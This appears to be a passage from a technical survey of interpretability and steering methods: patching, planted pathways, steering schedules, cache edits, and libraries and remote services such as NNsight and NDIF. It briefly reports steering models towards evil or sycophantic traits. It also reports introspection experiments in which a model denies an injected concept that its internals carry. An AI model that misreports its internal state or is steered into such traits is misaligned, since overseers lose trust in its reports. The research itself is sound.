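The opposite mistake is to conclude that a component doesn't matter because intervening on it had no effect. The backup heads described earlier can cause this mistake by compensating for the component, which researchers call self-repair. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites earlier work that found self-repair in large language models too.

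In an example with invented numbers, head A adds 3 to the logit difference and a later head B adds 0.5. If a researcher ablates A, B reads a changed residual stream and adds 2.6 instead of 0.5, so the logit difference falls by 0.9 rather than 3.

A researcher with read access can detect this by recording B's output in the unedited and edited runs and seeing that it rose by 2.1. The interface must therefore return activations from the edited run at sites after the edit. Without read access, the researcher can freeze B at its unedited output through a handle and ablate A again, which gives the full drop of 3. Freezing only B requires knowing that B is the backup. Otherwise, the researcher has to freeze all later components, as in path patching.

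### The dispute over subspace patches

Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that patching along a single direction can succeed through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Their toy network turns an input x into three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third, so the output equals x. The first number doesn't affect the output. The second is always 0, but changing it would change the output.

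A run on input 5 has the hidden state (5, 0, 5), and a run on input 1 has (1, 0, 1). Patching the first run into the second along the direction that weights the first two numbers equally adds 2 to each of them, because the states differ by 4 in the first number and not at all in the second, and the patch spreads that difference over both. The patched state is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the network's output for input 5, although the third number, which really carries the input, is still 1.

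They found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task. They looked for a direction that encodes which name came first with distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find the direction along which patching changes the answer most. They searched at the last token in layer 8, once in the MLP's neurons and once in the residual stream.

| Patched | Logit difference lost | Answers flipped |
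|---|---|---|
| all of the MLP | −8% | 0% |
| the direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| the same, without the part that the MLP's output matrix discards | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| all of the residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| the direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Patching all of the MLP didn't move the answer towards the other name, yet patching one direction in it removed almost half of the logit difference. That direction combined a part that varies with the prompt but that nothing reads with a part that can change the output but normally doesn't vary. Removing the first part, which has no effect by itself, eliminated most of the direction's effect. Makelov and colleagues consider the direction in the residual stream genuine and argue that patches there are less prone to this problem.

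They expect such directions to be common. In every MLP layer of GPT-2 small, the output matrix turns 3,072 neuron values into 768 numbers, so it discards at least three quarters of the dimensions. This leaves a lot of variation that an optimiser can combine with a dormant direction.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues published a reply that, according to Liu and Chen's *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), disputed how often such cases arise in practice. What counts as a false pathway is also open to argument, as Makelov and colleagues acknowledge about their own example. Rotating the toy network's coordinates makes the "illusory" direction the one that carries the signal, so the distinction is artificial in that network. Equivalently, the layer holds the information twice, with effects that cancel until the patch changes one copy. Makelov and colleagues reject this description for real models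 because it would require almost every MLP layer between two communicating components to contain such a cancelling pair.

In 2026, Liu and Chen planted hidden pathways in four models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. Switching the pathways off showed which successful patches had relied on them. On a task about "he" and "she", DAS trained on the altered models used the planted pathways for 81 to 100 percent of its successes when those pathways drove individual neurons outside their usual range. An optimiser therefore does use such a pathway when one exists. In all four models, the distance between the patched activation and natural ones identified the patches that relied on planted pathways no better than guessing, and often worse.

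In their own test, Liu and Chen record the activation range of each MLP neuron in later layers on ordinary prompts that produce the same answer, repeat the edited run with every neuron held within that range, and measure how much of the logit difference disappears. The test worked well when the pathway drove single neurons out of range. When each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the test often did little better than chance on the larger models.

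Liu and Chen then applied the test to unmodified models. Across ordinary patching methods, at most 0.8 percent of successes relied on out-of-range activity. They also made DAS avoid the direction it had found before and the main directions of variation at the site. In Pythia-6.9B, with only one of those main directions excluded, DAS still succeeded 2,232 times, and none of these successes relied on out-of-range activity, which fits the view that the genuine signal spreads beyond the excluded directions. But in Qwen2.5-7B, 49 of 154 successes on subject–verb agreement did rely on such activity. Liu and Chen call these 49 candidates because they can't confirm the mechanism without a planted pathway, and because holding neurons in range can itself trigger compensation in later layers.

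The evidence supports Wu and colleagues on ordinary patches, and Makelov and colleagues on what an optimiser can do. It doesn't show how common the problem is, because the test caught 80 to 94 percent of the planted cases with out-of-range neurons but at most 2.6 percent of the other planted cases.

To run this test, an interface must accept limits for every later neuron as well as the patch. For an edit at layer 40 of an 80-layer model with 32,768 neurons per MLP, the limits take

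40 × 32,768 × 2 limits × 2 bytes ≈ 5 MB

for each possible answer. The server can compute them from reference prompts, so the user needn't read any activations. It takes two edited passes, because the limits depend on the answer that the first one gives.

### From small models to large ones

None of these comparisons used a model with more than 32 billion parameters, and the most detailed ones used GPT-2 small, which has 124 million. Results from GPT-2 may not generalise. In the study of grammatical agreement, zero and mean ablation agreed least in GPT-2, so a researcher who had tested only that model would have overestimated how much the choice between them matters in Llama or Mistral.

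The experiments with planted pathways suggest the opposite. When DAS was trained on subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small with pathways that pushed neurons out of range, it relied on those pathways for 0.2 to 7 percent of its successes. The share was 17 to 26 percent in Pythia-1.4B, 46 to 47 percent in Pythia-6.9B, and 47 to 76 percent in Qwen2.5-7B. Liu and Chen also found that penalising unnatural activity in later layers cut the share on the pronoun task from nearly all successes to under 5 percent, but they tested this only on GPT-2.

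These models differ in more than size. Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B are almost equally large, but only Qwen2.5-7B showed candidate cases without planted pathways. The results therefore give no trend to extrapolate to a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. A researcher studying such a model through an interface would have to repeat the comparison on it, and could do so only if the interface let them set the replacement value, the positions and the set of layers.

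## Experiments on where and for how long to steer

Steering, like patching, requires a researcher to choose positions, but the researcher must also decide how many tokens to edit and how strongly. These choices affect each other, so an experiment that varies one can easily measure the effect of another by accident.

### Question tokens and response tokens

*Steer Like the LLM* compares steering only the response with steering the question as well. It steers three open models (Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B) towards evil, sycophantic or hallucinated answers, and a judge model scores each reply out of 100 for the trait and for coherence. The paper tunes each method's strength until average coherence reaches 80 and compares trait scores at that level, so that neither approach can score higher on the trait by making the text less coherent.

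Steering the question as well raised the average trait score across four single-layer methods from 79 to 83 in the smaller Llama, left it at about 93 in the larger one, and lowered it from 79 to 77 in Qwen. The paper reports no substantial difference, which is consistent with the 0.1-point difference between the averages over all 24 pairs of scores. For one method in the smaller Llama, however, the gap was 7.7 points.

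Varying the strength from token to token mattered more. When a small learned function set the strength at each token, the trait score was 10 to 12 points higher in all three models than with a constant strength trained in the same way.

### How much strength a position can take

Each schedule has its own workable range of strengths. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) tested four schedules on a Gemma and a Llama model, and set a different maximum for each:

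| Positions steered | Maximum strength, Gemma | Maximum strength, Llama |
|---|---|---|
| all prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| last prompt token only | 50 | 80 |
| all output tokens | 50 | 80 |
| all tokens | 3 | 3 |

At strength 3, the edit at the last prompt token is too weak, so a researcher who compared all four at that strength might wrongly conclude that this token is a bad place to steer. The number of edited positions doesn't predict the range, since the maximum is the same for all output tokens as for a single prompt token.

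Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, steered 13 models of 0.6 to 70 billion parameters at eleven strengths from −5 to 5 while the models wrote summaries. Beyond a strength of 2 in either direction, quality fell substantially in every model, though less in larger ones. The models first invented facts that suited the steering direction, and at higher strengths they repeated words associated with it. The usable range depended on the behaviour. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama, steering for sentiment at strengths between −1.5 and 1.5 left the summaries' similarity to reference summaries stable. Steering for toxicity had no effect on toxicity at strengths below 2, but the text already deteriorated above 1.

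An average effect can also hide large differences between prompts. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama, the average sentiment score was −0.08 without steering and 0.20 at strength 1, but each average had a spread of 0.5, which is larger than the shift. Braun and colleagues also cite several studies in which the effect of the same vector varied widely between inputs and was sometimes the opposite of the intended one. The user therefore needs a result for each prompt, as with ablation.

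### Steering only the beginning

*Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's most likely first tokens on school maths problems were answer-like ones such as "16", which start a reply without any working, and that steering shifted the model towards reasoning instead. It then applied the edit at a single generation step and varied which step. The effect of steering with the ten top-ranked features weakened gradually as the edit came later. With only the top feature, the effect dropped sharply after the first step and soon reached the unsteered level. Some unsteered replies ended after about three tokens, so a later edit could not affect them.

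The edit worked best at the last prompt position, which steering that begins with the first decode step would miss.

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, steered a short span starting at the last prompt token and left later tokens unedited. Across four models and five tasks, this often kept much of the control that steering every generated token gives, and did less harm to the models' general abilities. Sometimes one token was enough. The edit could still affect the format of the final answer after the model had written a stretch of reasoning.

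They give a partial explanation for why one token can do so much. Adding an instruction to a prompt gives later tokens something new to attend to, and an edit to an existing token can have the same effect on an attention head. Suppose a head reads two tokens with values 0 and 2, each with weight 1 before the weights are normalised. Its output is 1. An added prompt token with weight 2 and value 5 changes the output to

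(1 × 0 + 1 × 2 + 2 × 5) / 4 = 3

Editing the second token so that it has weight 3 and value 4 gives the same result without the added token:

(1 × 0 + 3 × 4) / 4 = 3

Zhu and Zhu prove that such an edit exists if some direction changes the token's key, and with it the head's attention, without changing its value. The proof covers one head at one layer and holds the rest of the context fixed. Each later token has its own query, so the match is exact only for some of them. For the others, the error is at most proportional to their distance from the matching set. In the experiments, the match also got worse with longer prompts and longer steered spans.

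### Editing the cache once

Belitsky and colleagues go further and leave the forward pass alone. They collect the cached keys and values at the last token of prompts whose worked examples show their reasoning, subtract the ones from prompts whose examples give only the answer, and average the differences. After the model has processed the user's prompt, they add the result to the cache at one position in every layer:

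K[layer] becomes K[layer] + a S[layer], and V[layer] becomes V[layer] + b T[layer]

where S and T are the average differences for keys and values, and a and b are strengths. By then, the model has already computed the scores for the first new token. Belitsky and colleagues therefore append a neutral token, such as a newline, and the pass that processes it reads the edited entries. An interface for cache steering has to let the user insert this token, or hold back the last token of the prompt until the edit is done. The payload is the size of one token's cache, which for the 70-billion-parameter model mentioned earlier is about 320 KiB.

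The cache steering experiments covered six models with up to 8 billion parameters on four reasoning benchmarks, which makes 24 combinations. When the model always picked its most likely token, cache steering beat the unsteered model in 20 combinations and beat ordinary activation steering in 19. But the activation steering baseline was weak, and beat the unsteered model in only 11. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt did better than cache steering in 11. When the model sampled its tokens, cache steering beat the unsteered model in 14 combinations, but did worse on the maths benchmark GSM8K for five of the six models.

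Cache steering had a much clearer effect on behaviour than on accuracy. It increased Llama-3.1-8B's average reply from 156 tokens to 297, while the added instruction increased it to 175. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, cache steering and the instruction both raised Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy from 40.4 to 44.95 percent. On a selection of harder maths problems, cache steering raised accuracy from 66.2 to 73.6 percent, while the instruction lowered it to 62.7.

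Belitsky and colleagues argue that a single edit is more stable than repeated steering. Their evidence includes a test on a 1-billion-parameter Llama, where accuracy stayed between about 52 and 56 percent across a wide range of steering strengths. The unsteered model scored 53.7 percent, so accuracy may have been stable partly because the edit had little effect. Steering many layers can also be stable. In *Steer Like the LLM*, constant vectors trained together, one per layer, reached trait scores of 96 to 99 at a coherence of 80, compared with 72 to 89 for a vector at one layer. Training them together probably lets each vector adjust for the effects of the others.

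### Replacing, adding, and writing a new state

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) compares four edits that can each change a model's answer: replacing one activation, replacing the activations at that layer and all later layers, adding a fixed vector, and changing the value of a variable the model uses in its computation.

The last kind needs a task in which the researcher knows what should happen next. Suppose a model is keeping a running total of 5. If an edit changes the stored total to 8, the model should write 10 when the next instruction is "add 2" and 16 when it is "double it". An edit that only pushes the model towards writing "10" would give 10 in both cases.

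Shih and colleagues used a task with eight states instead of a total. Part of each state depends only on which moves have occurred, while a hidden bit also depends on their order. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to write down the state after every move. At the token that records the hidden bit, they edited the residual stream at layer 12:

h becomes h + P(average activation for the new state − average activation for the old state)

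Here P keeps only 16 directions that separate the two values of the bit. The written token stayed the same, so only the model's internal record changed. They call this record a register.

They tried two sets of rules for combining moves. The next state followed the edited bit in 80 percent of tests under one and 91 percent under the other, against about 2 percent for the same edit in random directions. When they changed the upcoming move, the next state changed with it. They also copied in an activation from a real run that had continued to a conflicting next state. Under the first set of rules, the model followed the current prompt's move in 80 percent of cases and the copied run's continuation in 20 percent. The main result held in a second model, Mistral-7B. The effect was weaker when the model wrote its own trace. Among runs that were correct up to the edit, the final answer followed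 the edited state in 72 and 85 percent.

A steering vector could look almost as successful as the register edit on the same task. When a function vector, made by averaging the outputs of a few influential attention heads, was added, the model wrote the intended next state 64 percent of the time. But this change was 2.19 times as large as the register edit, and at most 13 percent of its squared length lay in the register's 16 directions.

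They then moved to ordinary word tasks, turning verbs into the past tense in Qwen2.5-7B and translating English into Spanish in Llama-3.1-8B. One prompt gave ten correct examples, and the other shuffled the answers between the examples so that they no longer showed the task. They made all edits during the run on the shuffled prompt, at the last token. The score is the gain in the right answer's log-probability relative to an alternative, divided by the gain from replacing the activations at the chosen layer and every later one.

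| Edit to the shuffled run | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| correct-prompt activations at the chosen layer and all later ones | 1 | 1 |
| correct-prompt activation at the chosen layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| steering vector | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| steering vector, shrunk to the size of the natural difference | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| natural difference, enlarged to the vector's length | 0.612 | −0.101 |
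| average natural difference, same length | 0.613 | 0.085 |
| another task's steering vector, same length | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| random vector, same length | 0.175 | −0.316 |

The natural difference is the difference between the two prompts' activations at that layer. The steering vector was 77 times as long as the typical natural difference in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. Only the oversized vector worked, and in Qwen several other structured directions of that size worked about as well.

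The edit in the first row was bound to recover most of the answer, because the last layer's activation at the last position determines the next-token scores. The second row is also weaker evidence than it looks. The chosen layers, block 7 in Qwen and block 8 in Llama, come early in both models, so the last token's activation may not yet contain much information from the examples, and the earlier tokens still came from the shuffled prompt. Shih and colleagues acknowledge that the task could be represented elsewhere or spread over several activations. They also picked one task and one layer per model because steering worked well there, so the difference between the two columns may not hold for Qwen and Llama in general.

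### Why a changed answer isn't enough

Many different activations give the same token the highest score. An edit can therefore produce the same right answer either by restoring what the model would have computed from a better prompt, or by pushing the scores towards that answer through a route the model doesn't normally use.

Two further tests by Shih and colleagues support the second explanation for their word tasks. In one, they added the vector at its usual layer and subtracted it again at a later one. If the model had turned the edit into a lasting representation of the task, the effect should have survived. In all 14 cases it disappeared unless the subtraction came late, from about block 18 onwards in Llama and block 22 in Qwen. In the other, the prompt assigned the correct answer to one of two arbitrary labels. When the labels were swapped, the unedited models mostly changed their answers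 to match, but the effect of steering didn't reverse.

*Steer Like the LLM* directly measured how far steered activations are from those that a successful prompt produces. With single-layer steering, activations at the steered layer were further from the prompted ones than unsteered activations were, but in later layers they were closer. The model may therefore partly recover a natural state after an unnatural edit. This is in tension with the subtraction test, though the paper measured distance on sycophantic replies and the subtraction test measured effects on short answers.

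The finding that one steered token can shape a whole reply is easier to reconcile with the subtraction test because the two experiments removed the vector at different points. Shih and colleagues removed it within the same pass, while Zhu and Zhu stopped adding it in later passes, when its effects were already in the cache and the text.

### Injecting a concept and asking about it

Anthropic's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) used steering to study whether a model can report on its own internal state. Lindsey made a vector for a concept by recording activations for a word and subtracting the average over other words. He told Claude, Anthropic's model, that a researcher might inject a thought, added the vector, and asked whether Claude detected an injected thought and what it was about. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the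 thought and identified its concept about 20 percent of the time. It never claimed to detect one in 100 trials without an added vector. Weaker vectors had no visible effect, and stronger ones disrupted the text.

A model's report of an injection is informative when it comes before the model has mentioned the concept, because after that the model could work out what was injected by reading its own reply. In another experiment, Lindsey put an unrelated word into Claude's reply and asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually said it was an accident. When he also injected the word's concept at positions before the word, Claude more often accepted the word as its own. To repeat this, a user has to write part of the model's reply and inject the concept only at chosen earlier tokens.

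In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues injected concepts into an earlier part of a conversation with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and asked about them afterwards. The model denied any injection in its replies, although its intermediate layers carried a clear signal of it. When the prompt explained how such introspection could work, the detection rate rose from under 1 percent to almost 40 percent, with hardly any more false alarms. If a server rebuilt the cache from the text before the question was asked, it would erase the injection, and the experiment could not test whether the model detects it.

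### Controls that the interface has to allow

A steering vector can raise the score of "yes" regardless of the question, which would look like detection in a concept-injection experiment. Asking the steered model an unrelated question whose answer is "no" would expose this. Other controls need more from the interface:

| Control | What it tests | What the interface must accept |
|---|---|---|
| strength 0 | whether the steering software changes the output by itself | a zero strength that runs the same code as any other |
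| random vector of equal length | whether any push of that size would do | vectors from the user, without hidden rescaling |
| another task's vector, equal length | whether the effect is specific to this behaviour | several vectors, scaled to a common length |
| vector at its natural size | whether the effect needs an unnaturally large edit | a separate strength for each prompt |
| same edit at other positions | whether the chosen position matters | a list of positions, and a strength for each |
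| vector subtracted at a later layer | whether the effect outlasts the vector | two edits in one pass |

In the word tasks, steering Qwen with another task's vector worked as well as using the right one, while a random vector had only a third of the effect. A random vector alone would have been a poor control, because it would have suggested that the effect was specific to the right task's direction.

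The cleanest way to compare choices of position is to keep everything else the same. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) describes such a design for reducing toxic text and for inducing fear or sadness. Its methods use the same direction, layer, strength per token, decoding settings and steering budget, and differ only in which tokens they steer. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) provides a natural baseline, in which each position has the same fixed chance of being steered. To compare a chosen set of tokens with a random set of the same size, the user has to be able to send a mask, a list that marks each position as steered or not. For generated tokens, the server has to either draw the mask during generation or accept a list long enough to cover the reply.

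These controls multiply the number of runs. Testing a steering vector, a random vector and another task's vector at ten nonzero strengths and four sets of positions requires 120 settings, plus one unsteered run. With 250 prompts and replies of 150 tokens, that is about 4.5 million generated tokens for one behaviour at one layer. A server can batch replies from different settings together only if it accepts a different edit for each row.

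## How research libraries and remote services let users specify edits

Researchers who run a model on their own machine can make every edit described so far, because they can run their own code in the middle of a forward pass. Depending on the library, they describe an edit as a function attached to part of the model, a set of fields to fill in, or a block of code that runs between the model's own steps. The form of the description matters more when someone else runs the model, since the host has to receive the description, check it and carry it out alongside other users' requests.

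### Hooks and hook points

PyTorch, the framework in which researchers write most of their models, divides a model into modules, such as layers and MLPs. A user can attach a function called a hook to any module to read or change its input or output. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues needed six lines of hook code for the edit that made Llama produce "lie" instead of "truth". The last line removes the hook, because otherwise the edit would apply to every later run.

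During generation, a plain hook runs at every decode step unless the user's code counts the passes. It can also access only a module's inputs and outputs. To change a value that a module computes and uses internally, the user has to rewrite the model's code, as the graphpatch documentation notes.

TransformerLens, a library for studying GPT-style models, names the important activations. Its version of a transformer passes each of them through a hook point, such as `blocks.5.hook_resid_post` for the residual stream after block 5, or `blocks.5.attn.hook_z` for the outputs of that block's heads before the output projection. To specify an edit, the user supplies a hook point's name and a function. Because the correct site for ablating a head has its own name, users are less likely to make the mistake that Huang found. But someone has to write or convert each model to include the hook points.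 When Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared libraries in 2024, TransformerLens took 20.6 seconds to load Llama-3.1-8B, while pyvene and NNsight each took about 6 seconds.

### An edit as a configuration

In pyvene, the user describes an edit mainly with settings. The following code patches GPT-2 small's residual stream at the country's name from the Spain prompt into the Italy prompt. `spain` and `italy` are the tokenised prompts.

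```python
patcher = pv.IntervenableModel(
    {"layer": 5, "component": "block_output",
     "intervention_type": pv.VanillaIntervention}, model=gpt2)
_, patched = patcher(base=italy, sources=[spain],
                     unit_locations={"sources->base": 3})
```

In pyvene, `VanillaIntervention` replaces an activation with the one from the source prompt, and `AdditionIntervention` adds the source's activation instead. The library runs the source prompt, stores the activation and writes it into the other run, so the user never writes a hook.

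The user can save these settings to a file and share it, so another researcher can repeat the edit without reading the code. Settings can also describe fairly complicated experiments. For example, Wu and colleagues run a model on "The language of Spain is" and copy the activation at "language" into a run on "The capital of Italy is". They then copy the activation at "is" from that edited run into a run on "The capital of Spain is", and "Italian" appears among the five most likely next tokens. Causal scrubbing also requires copying activations out of an edited run.

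Location 3 in the code is the fourth token, "Spain". The tutorial *Introduction to pyvene* (Wu, 2024) describes it as the third token, but gets an identical result by zeroing row 3 of an array that counts from 0. A researcher who trusted the description would enter 4 for "Spain", patch the next token, "is", instead, and could wrongly conclude that the activation at "Spain" has little effect.

### An edit as code between the model's steps

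In NNsight, the user opens a block of code and refers to the model's internal values as if they already existed:

```python
with model.trace([spain, italy]):
    block = model.transformer.h[5]
    block.output[1, 3] = block.output[0, 3]
    scores = model.output.logits[1, -1].save()
```

This is the same patch with both prompts, given as text, in one batch. Row 0 is the Spain prompt and row 1 is the Italy prompt. The third line copies the activation from one row to the other, and the fourth keeps the scores for the next token. Only values the user marks with `save` remain after the run ends.

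Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues use a similar patch on Llama-3.1-8B, copying activations from "The Colosseum is located in the city of" into the same sentence about the Louvre, and the answer changes from "Paris" to "Rome". They have to give different positions for the two landmarks, 5 and 6, because the names have different numbers of tokens and the software pads the shorter prompt on the left and counts the padding in each position.

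Generation shows the difference between the two styles more clearly. The next two pieces of code add a vector `v` at strength 4 while the model extends a 12-token prompt by three tokens. In pyvene:

```python
steerer = pv.IntervenableModel(
    {"layer": 5, "component": "block_output",
     "intervention_type": pv.AdditionIntervention}, model=gpt2)
_, reply = steerer.generate(prompt, source_representations=4 * v,
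                            max_length=15)
```

In NNsight:

```python
with model.generate(prompt, max_new_tokens=3) as tracer:
    for step in tracer.iter[:3]:
        model.transformer.h[5].output[:, -1] += 4 * v
    reply = tracer.result.save()
```

The NNsight loop explicitly edits the last position in each of three passes, which are positions 12, 13 and 14 in the trace of the 12-token prompt given earlier. Starting the range at 1 would skip prefill. The pyvene call doesn't show whether the vector is also added at the prompt's positions, so the user has to know the library's default. Wu and colleagues describe the same kind of call as adding the vector at each decoding step. pyvene keeps a counter for each hook so that the hook can act at a chosen step, which a plain PyTorch hook doesn't do by itself.

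According to the *nnsight* page on PyPI, the loop's range must have an end, or the code after the loop won't run. Here, that would skip the line that saves the reply.

| | How the user names the site | How the user limits an edit to one decode step | What the user writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch hooks | module object | own code has to count the passes | a function |
| TransformerLens | name of a hook point | own code has to count the passes | a function |
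| pyvene | layer, component and unit | built-in counter | settings, or a function for unusual edits |
| NNsight | path to a module | loop over the steps | a block of code |

Speed is a weak reason to prefer one library over another. In the 2024 comparison, TransformerLens, pyvene and NNsight each took 0.33 to 0.35 seconds to patch a batch of 32 prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, although TransformerLens was almost three times slower than the others on GPT-2 XL.

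Some older comparisons of these libraries are out of date. For example, the graphpatch documentation describes NNsight as limited to module inputs and outputs, but NNsight 0.8.4, which is listed on PyPI, can also trace into a module's own code.

### The intervention graph

A hook is a function in the user's own program, so running it on another machine means sending code there. NNsight (Fiotto-Kaufman et al., 2024) avoids this by recording the user's block of code instead of executing it. The resulting intervention graph lists each operation and the values it needs, and NNsight can send it to a server as JSON.

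They define the graph by starting from the model itself, which is a network of values V and operations A. In the patch above, the output of block 5 is a value, and block 6 is an operation that takes it as input. An edit is a second, smaller network with its own values V′ and operations A′. Two kinds of connection join the edit to the model:

- A getter passes one of the model's values to an operation in the edit, so getters are pairs in V × A′.
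- A setter passes one of the edit's values to an operation in the model, so setters are pairs in V′ × A.

For the patch, the getter reads the output of block 5, an array that holds both rows. The edit copies position 3 of row 0 into position 3 of row 1. The setter passes the changed array to block 6, which runs normally. Saving the scores requires only a getter.

The combined graph can't contain cycles, or the server would have no order in which to compute it. Suppose a user reads the output of block 9 and writes it over the output of block 4 in the same run. Block 5 can't start until it has the new value, but that value depends on block 9, which depends on block 5. An edit's getter therefore can't read a value that depends on the operation receiving the setter's output. The edit's own operations can't form a loop either.

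The patch between two prompts obeys the rule because it reads from block 5 and writes to block 6's input. By then block 5 has run on both prompts, and block 6 can't affect its output. The graph treats the whole batch as one array and doesn't record that the rows are independent, so copying from block 9 of the Spain row to block 4 of the Italy row would break the rule too. The user has to run the Spain prompt first and write the value into the Italy run in a second pass.

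NNsight allows this with a session, which sends several passes to the server as one request. Later passes can use values from earlier ones without the user downloading and re-uploading them, so a session serves the same purpose as the handles described for activation patching. All four runs of path patching could go into one session. A source run can also stop early. NDIF's *NNsight Best Practices* recommends stopping the model after the last layer the user needs and reports that this often makes such runs two to five times faster.

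A host has to check the combined graph for cycles, because edits that create no cycle separately can create one together. Heads A and B in one layer run in parallel, so one edit may write A's output into B's input, and another may write B's output into A's input. With both edits, each head's input depends on the other's output, so neither head can run first.

The PyPI page describes the current version more simply. Users write ordinary Python in the order in which the model computes, and reading a module's output gives the actual array once the model reaches that module. The rule still applies, but it now governs the order of lines. Code can't read block 9 and then change block 4, because block 4 has already run by then.

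### NDIF: many users, one loaded model

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) runs NNsight edits on models that it keeps loaded on shared hardware. The user adds `remote=True` to the first line of the block, and the rest of the code stays the same. In the design that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues published, a request then goes through these steps:

1. NNsight turns the block into a graph and sends it to NDIF, which puts it in a queue for the chosen model.
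2. Large models are split across many GPUs, and each GPU group (a shard) receives the full graph but holds only part of the model.
3. When an edit touches an array that is spread over several shards, NDIF gathers the pieces, applies the edit to the complete array and splits it up again. The user can write the edit as if the model sat on one machine.
4. NDIF stores the saved values and tells the user's machine to collect them.

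Users shared a loaded model by taking turns. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues planned to let several users share one forward pass and to confine each user's operations to that user's rows of the batch. Otherwise, a line such as `output[:] = 0` would set the activations of everyone in the batch to zero.

The time savings come from loading. These are their figures for Llama-3.1-70B and the smaller 8B model, with one batch of 32 prompts:

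| | 8B, own cluster | 8B, NDIF | 70B, own cluster | 70B, NDIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loading the model | 6.0 s | 0.5 s | 43.6 s | 0.7 s |
| Patching one batch | 0.33 s | 1.00 s | 1.99 s | 2.37 s |

Each batch takes longer on NDIF, so a researcher with suitable hardware eventually finishes sooner by running the model locally. At these speeds, the local machine catches up after about 8 batches for the small model and 114 for the large one. The sweep of 8,000 patched runs described earlier is 250 batches, which would take about nine minutes locally and ten on NDIF if each batch were a separate request. NDIF therefore mainly helps people who don't have the hardware, or who want to run a few experiments without setting anything up.

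Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argued that many researchers were in that position. They took 184 papers on the internals of open-weight models from the references of one review and recorded the largest model in each. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6 percent used only models that scored 40 percent or less on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25 percent. The median released model was 2.7 times as large as the median studied model in 2019–2020, and 10.3 times as large by 2024. The survey ends in 2024, and it doesn't show how much the choice of small models was due to the cost of large ones rather than other reasons, such as the existing work on GPT-2 small. But the experiments on replacement values described earlier, some of them from 2026, also used models with no more than 32 billion parameters.

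NDIF now offers users a free service on Delta, a computing cluster at the University of Illinois (NDIF, *The Fabric*). Educational and research users need a U.S. affiliation or collaborator, and they can run experiments from a web page without writing code. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists Llama-3.1-405B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B among the available models, and NDIF offers to load others on request, including checkpoints. A researcher patching between two checkpoints could therefore request both, if their developers have published the weights.

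Other groups can run the same software. *eDIF* (2025) describes a European service that accepts the same NNsight requests and processes them in order of arrival, so one user's long job delays everyone behind it.

### Accepting a program or a form

A host could accept much simpler requests than NNsight does. The simplest would have four fields, for layer, position, vector v and strength a, and the server would replace the activation h with h + a v. This is enough for an ordinary steering vector at a fixed position. A user with read access could also use it for patching, by reading the current activation in one run and sending the difference between the new value and that activation in the next.

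This trick fails when an experiment makes several edits at once. In the two-layer toy model from the discussion of path patching, layer 1 outputs 2, layer 2 outputs 9, and the result is 12. Suppose a user wants to set layer 1 to 0 while holding layer 2 at 9, which should give 10. Calculated from the unedited run, the change to layer 2 is 9 − 9 = 0. But with layer 1 at 0, layer 2 outputs 3, so adding 0 gives a result of 4. The user would have to run the model with only layer 1 edited to learn that the correct change is 6. A fifth field that allowed "replace" as well as "add" would avoid the extra run.

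Other methods need more fields: a list of edits, a source prompt, a threshold, a start and a stop. pyvene has built-in edits that users configure with such settings, and users can supply their own function when none of these fits. In the tutorial, however, Wu promises saving and loading only for the built-in edits, so the description of a custom edit again has to include code.

A program can express edits that the host did not anticipate. Someone can rotate activations, rescale them to their original length or try a formula from a new paper in a line or two of code. Users of a form have to wait for the host to add such options. Some methods hardly fit a form. Optimal ablation and distributed alignment search need gradients and a training loop, and Kang and Kim's method retries each token until the result passes a test. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues include an example that trains a small add-on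 to a 70-billion-parameter model in a single remote request.

For the host, that freedom makes each request harder to contain. A program that saves the residual stream after all 80 layers for a prompt of 128,000 tokens asks for

80 × 128,000 × 16 KB ≈ 168 GB

and a training loop can occupy the model for as long as its author likes. With a form, the host knows the memory and time that a request will need before it starts. With programs, the host has to set limits and enforce them during the run.

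How much isolation a program needs depends on what it may contain. Garçon, an internal system at Anthropic, lets researchers attach arbitrary code to a model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues point out that this makes sharing unsafe, so each user needs a separate copy of the model. One copy of a 405-billion-parameter model, at 2 bytes per parameter, takes 810 GB of GPU memory. The intervention graph lets users share a model safely because it can contain only operations that NNsight recognises (217 basic PyTorch operations and some special ones) and because NDIF removes the edit after the run. NDIF also gives users a copy of the weights instead of the originals, so they cannot damage the shared model.

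That last safeguard protects the weights from changes but doesn't keep them secret. NDIF doesn't need to keep them secret, since anyone with the developer's permission can download them. A developer that accepted programs for a closed model would have to check what each program saves as well as what it changes, because a program that can read a weight matrix can return it.

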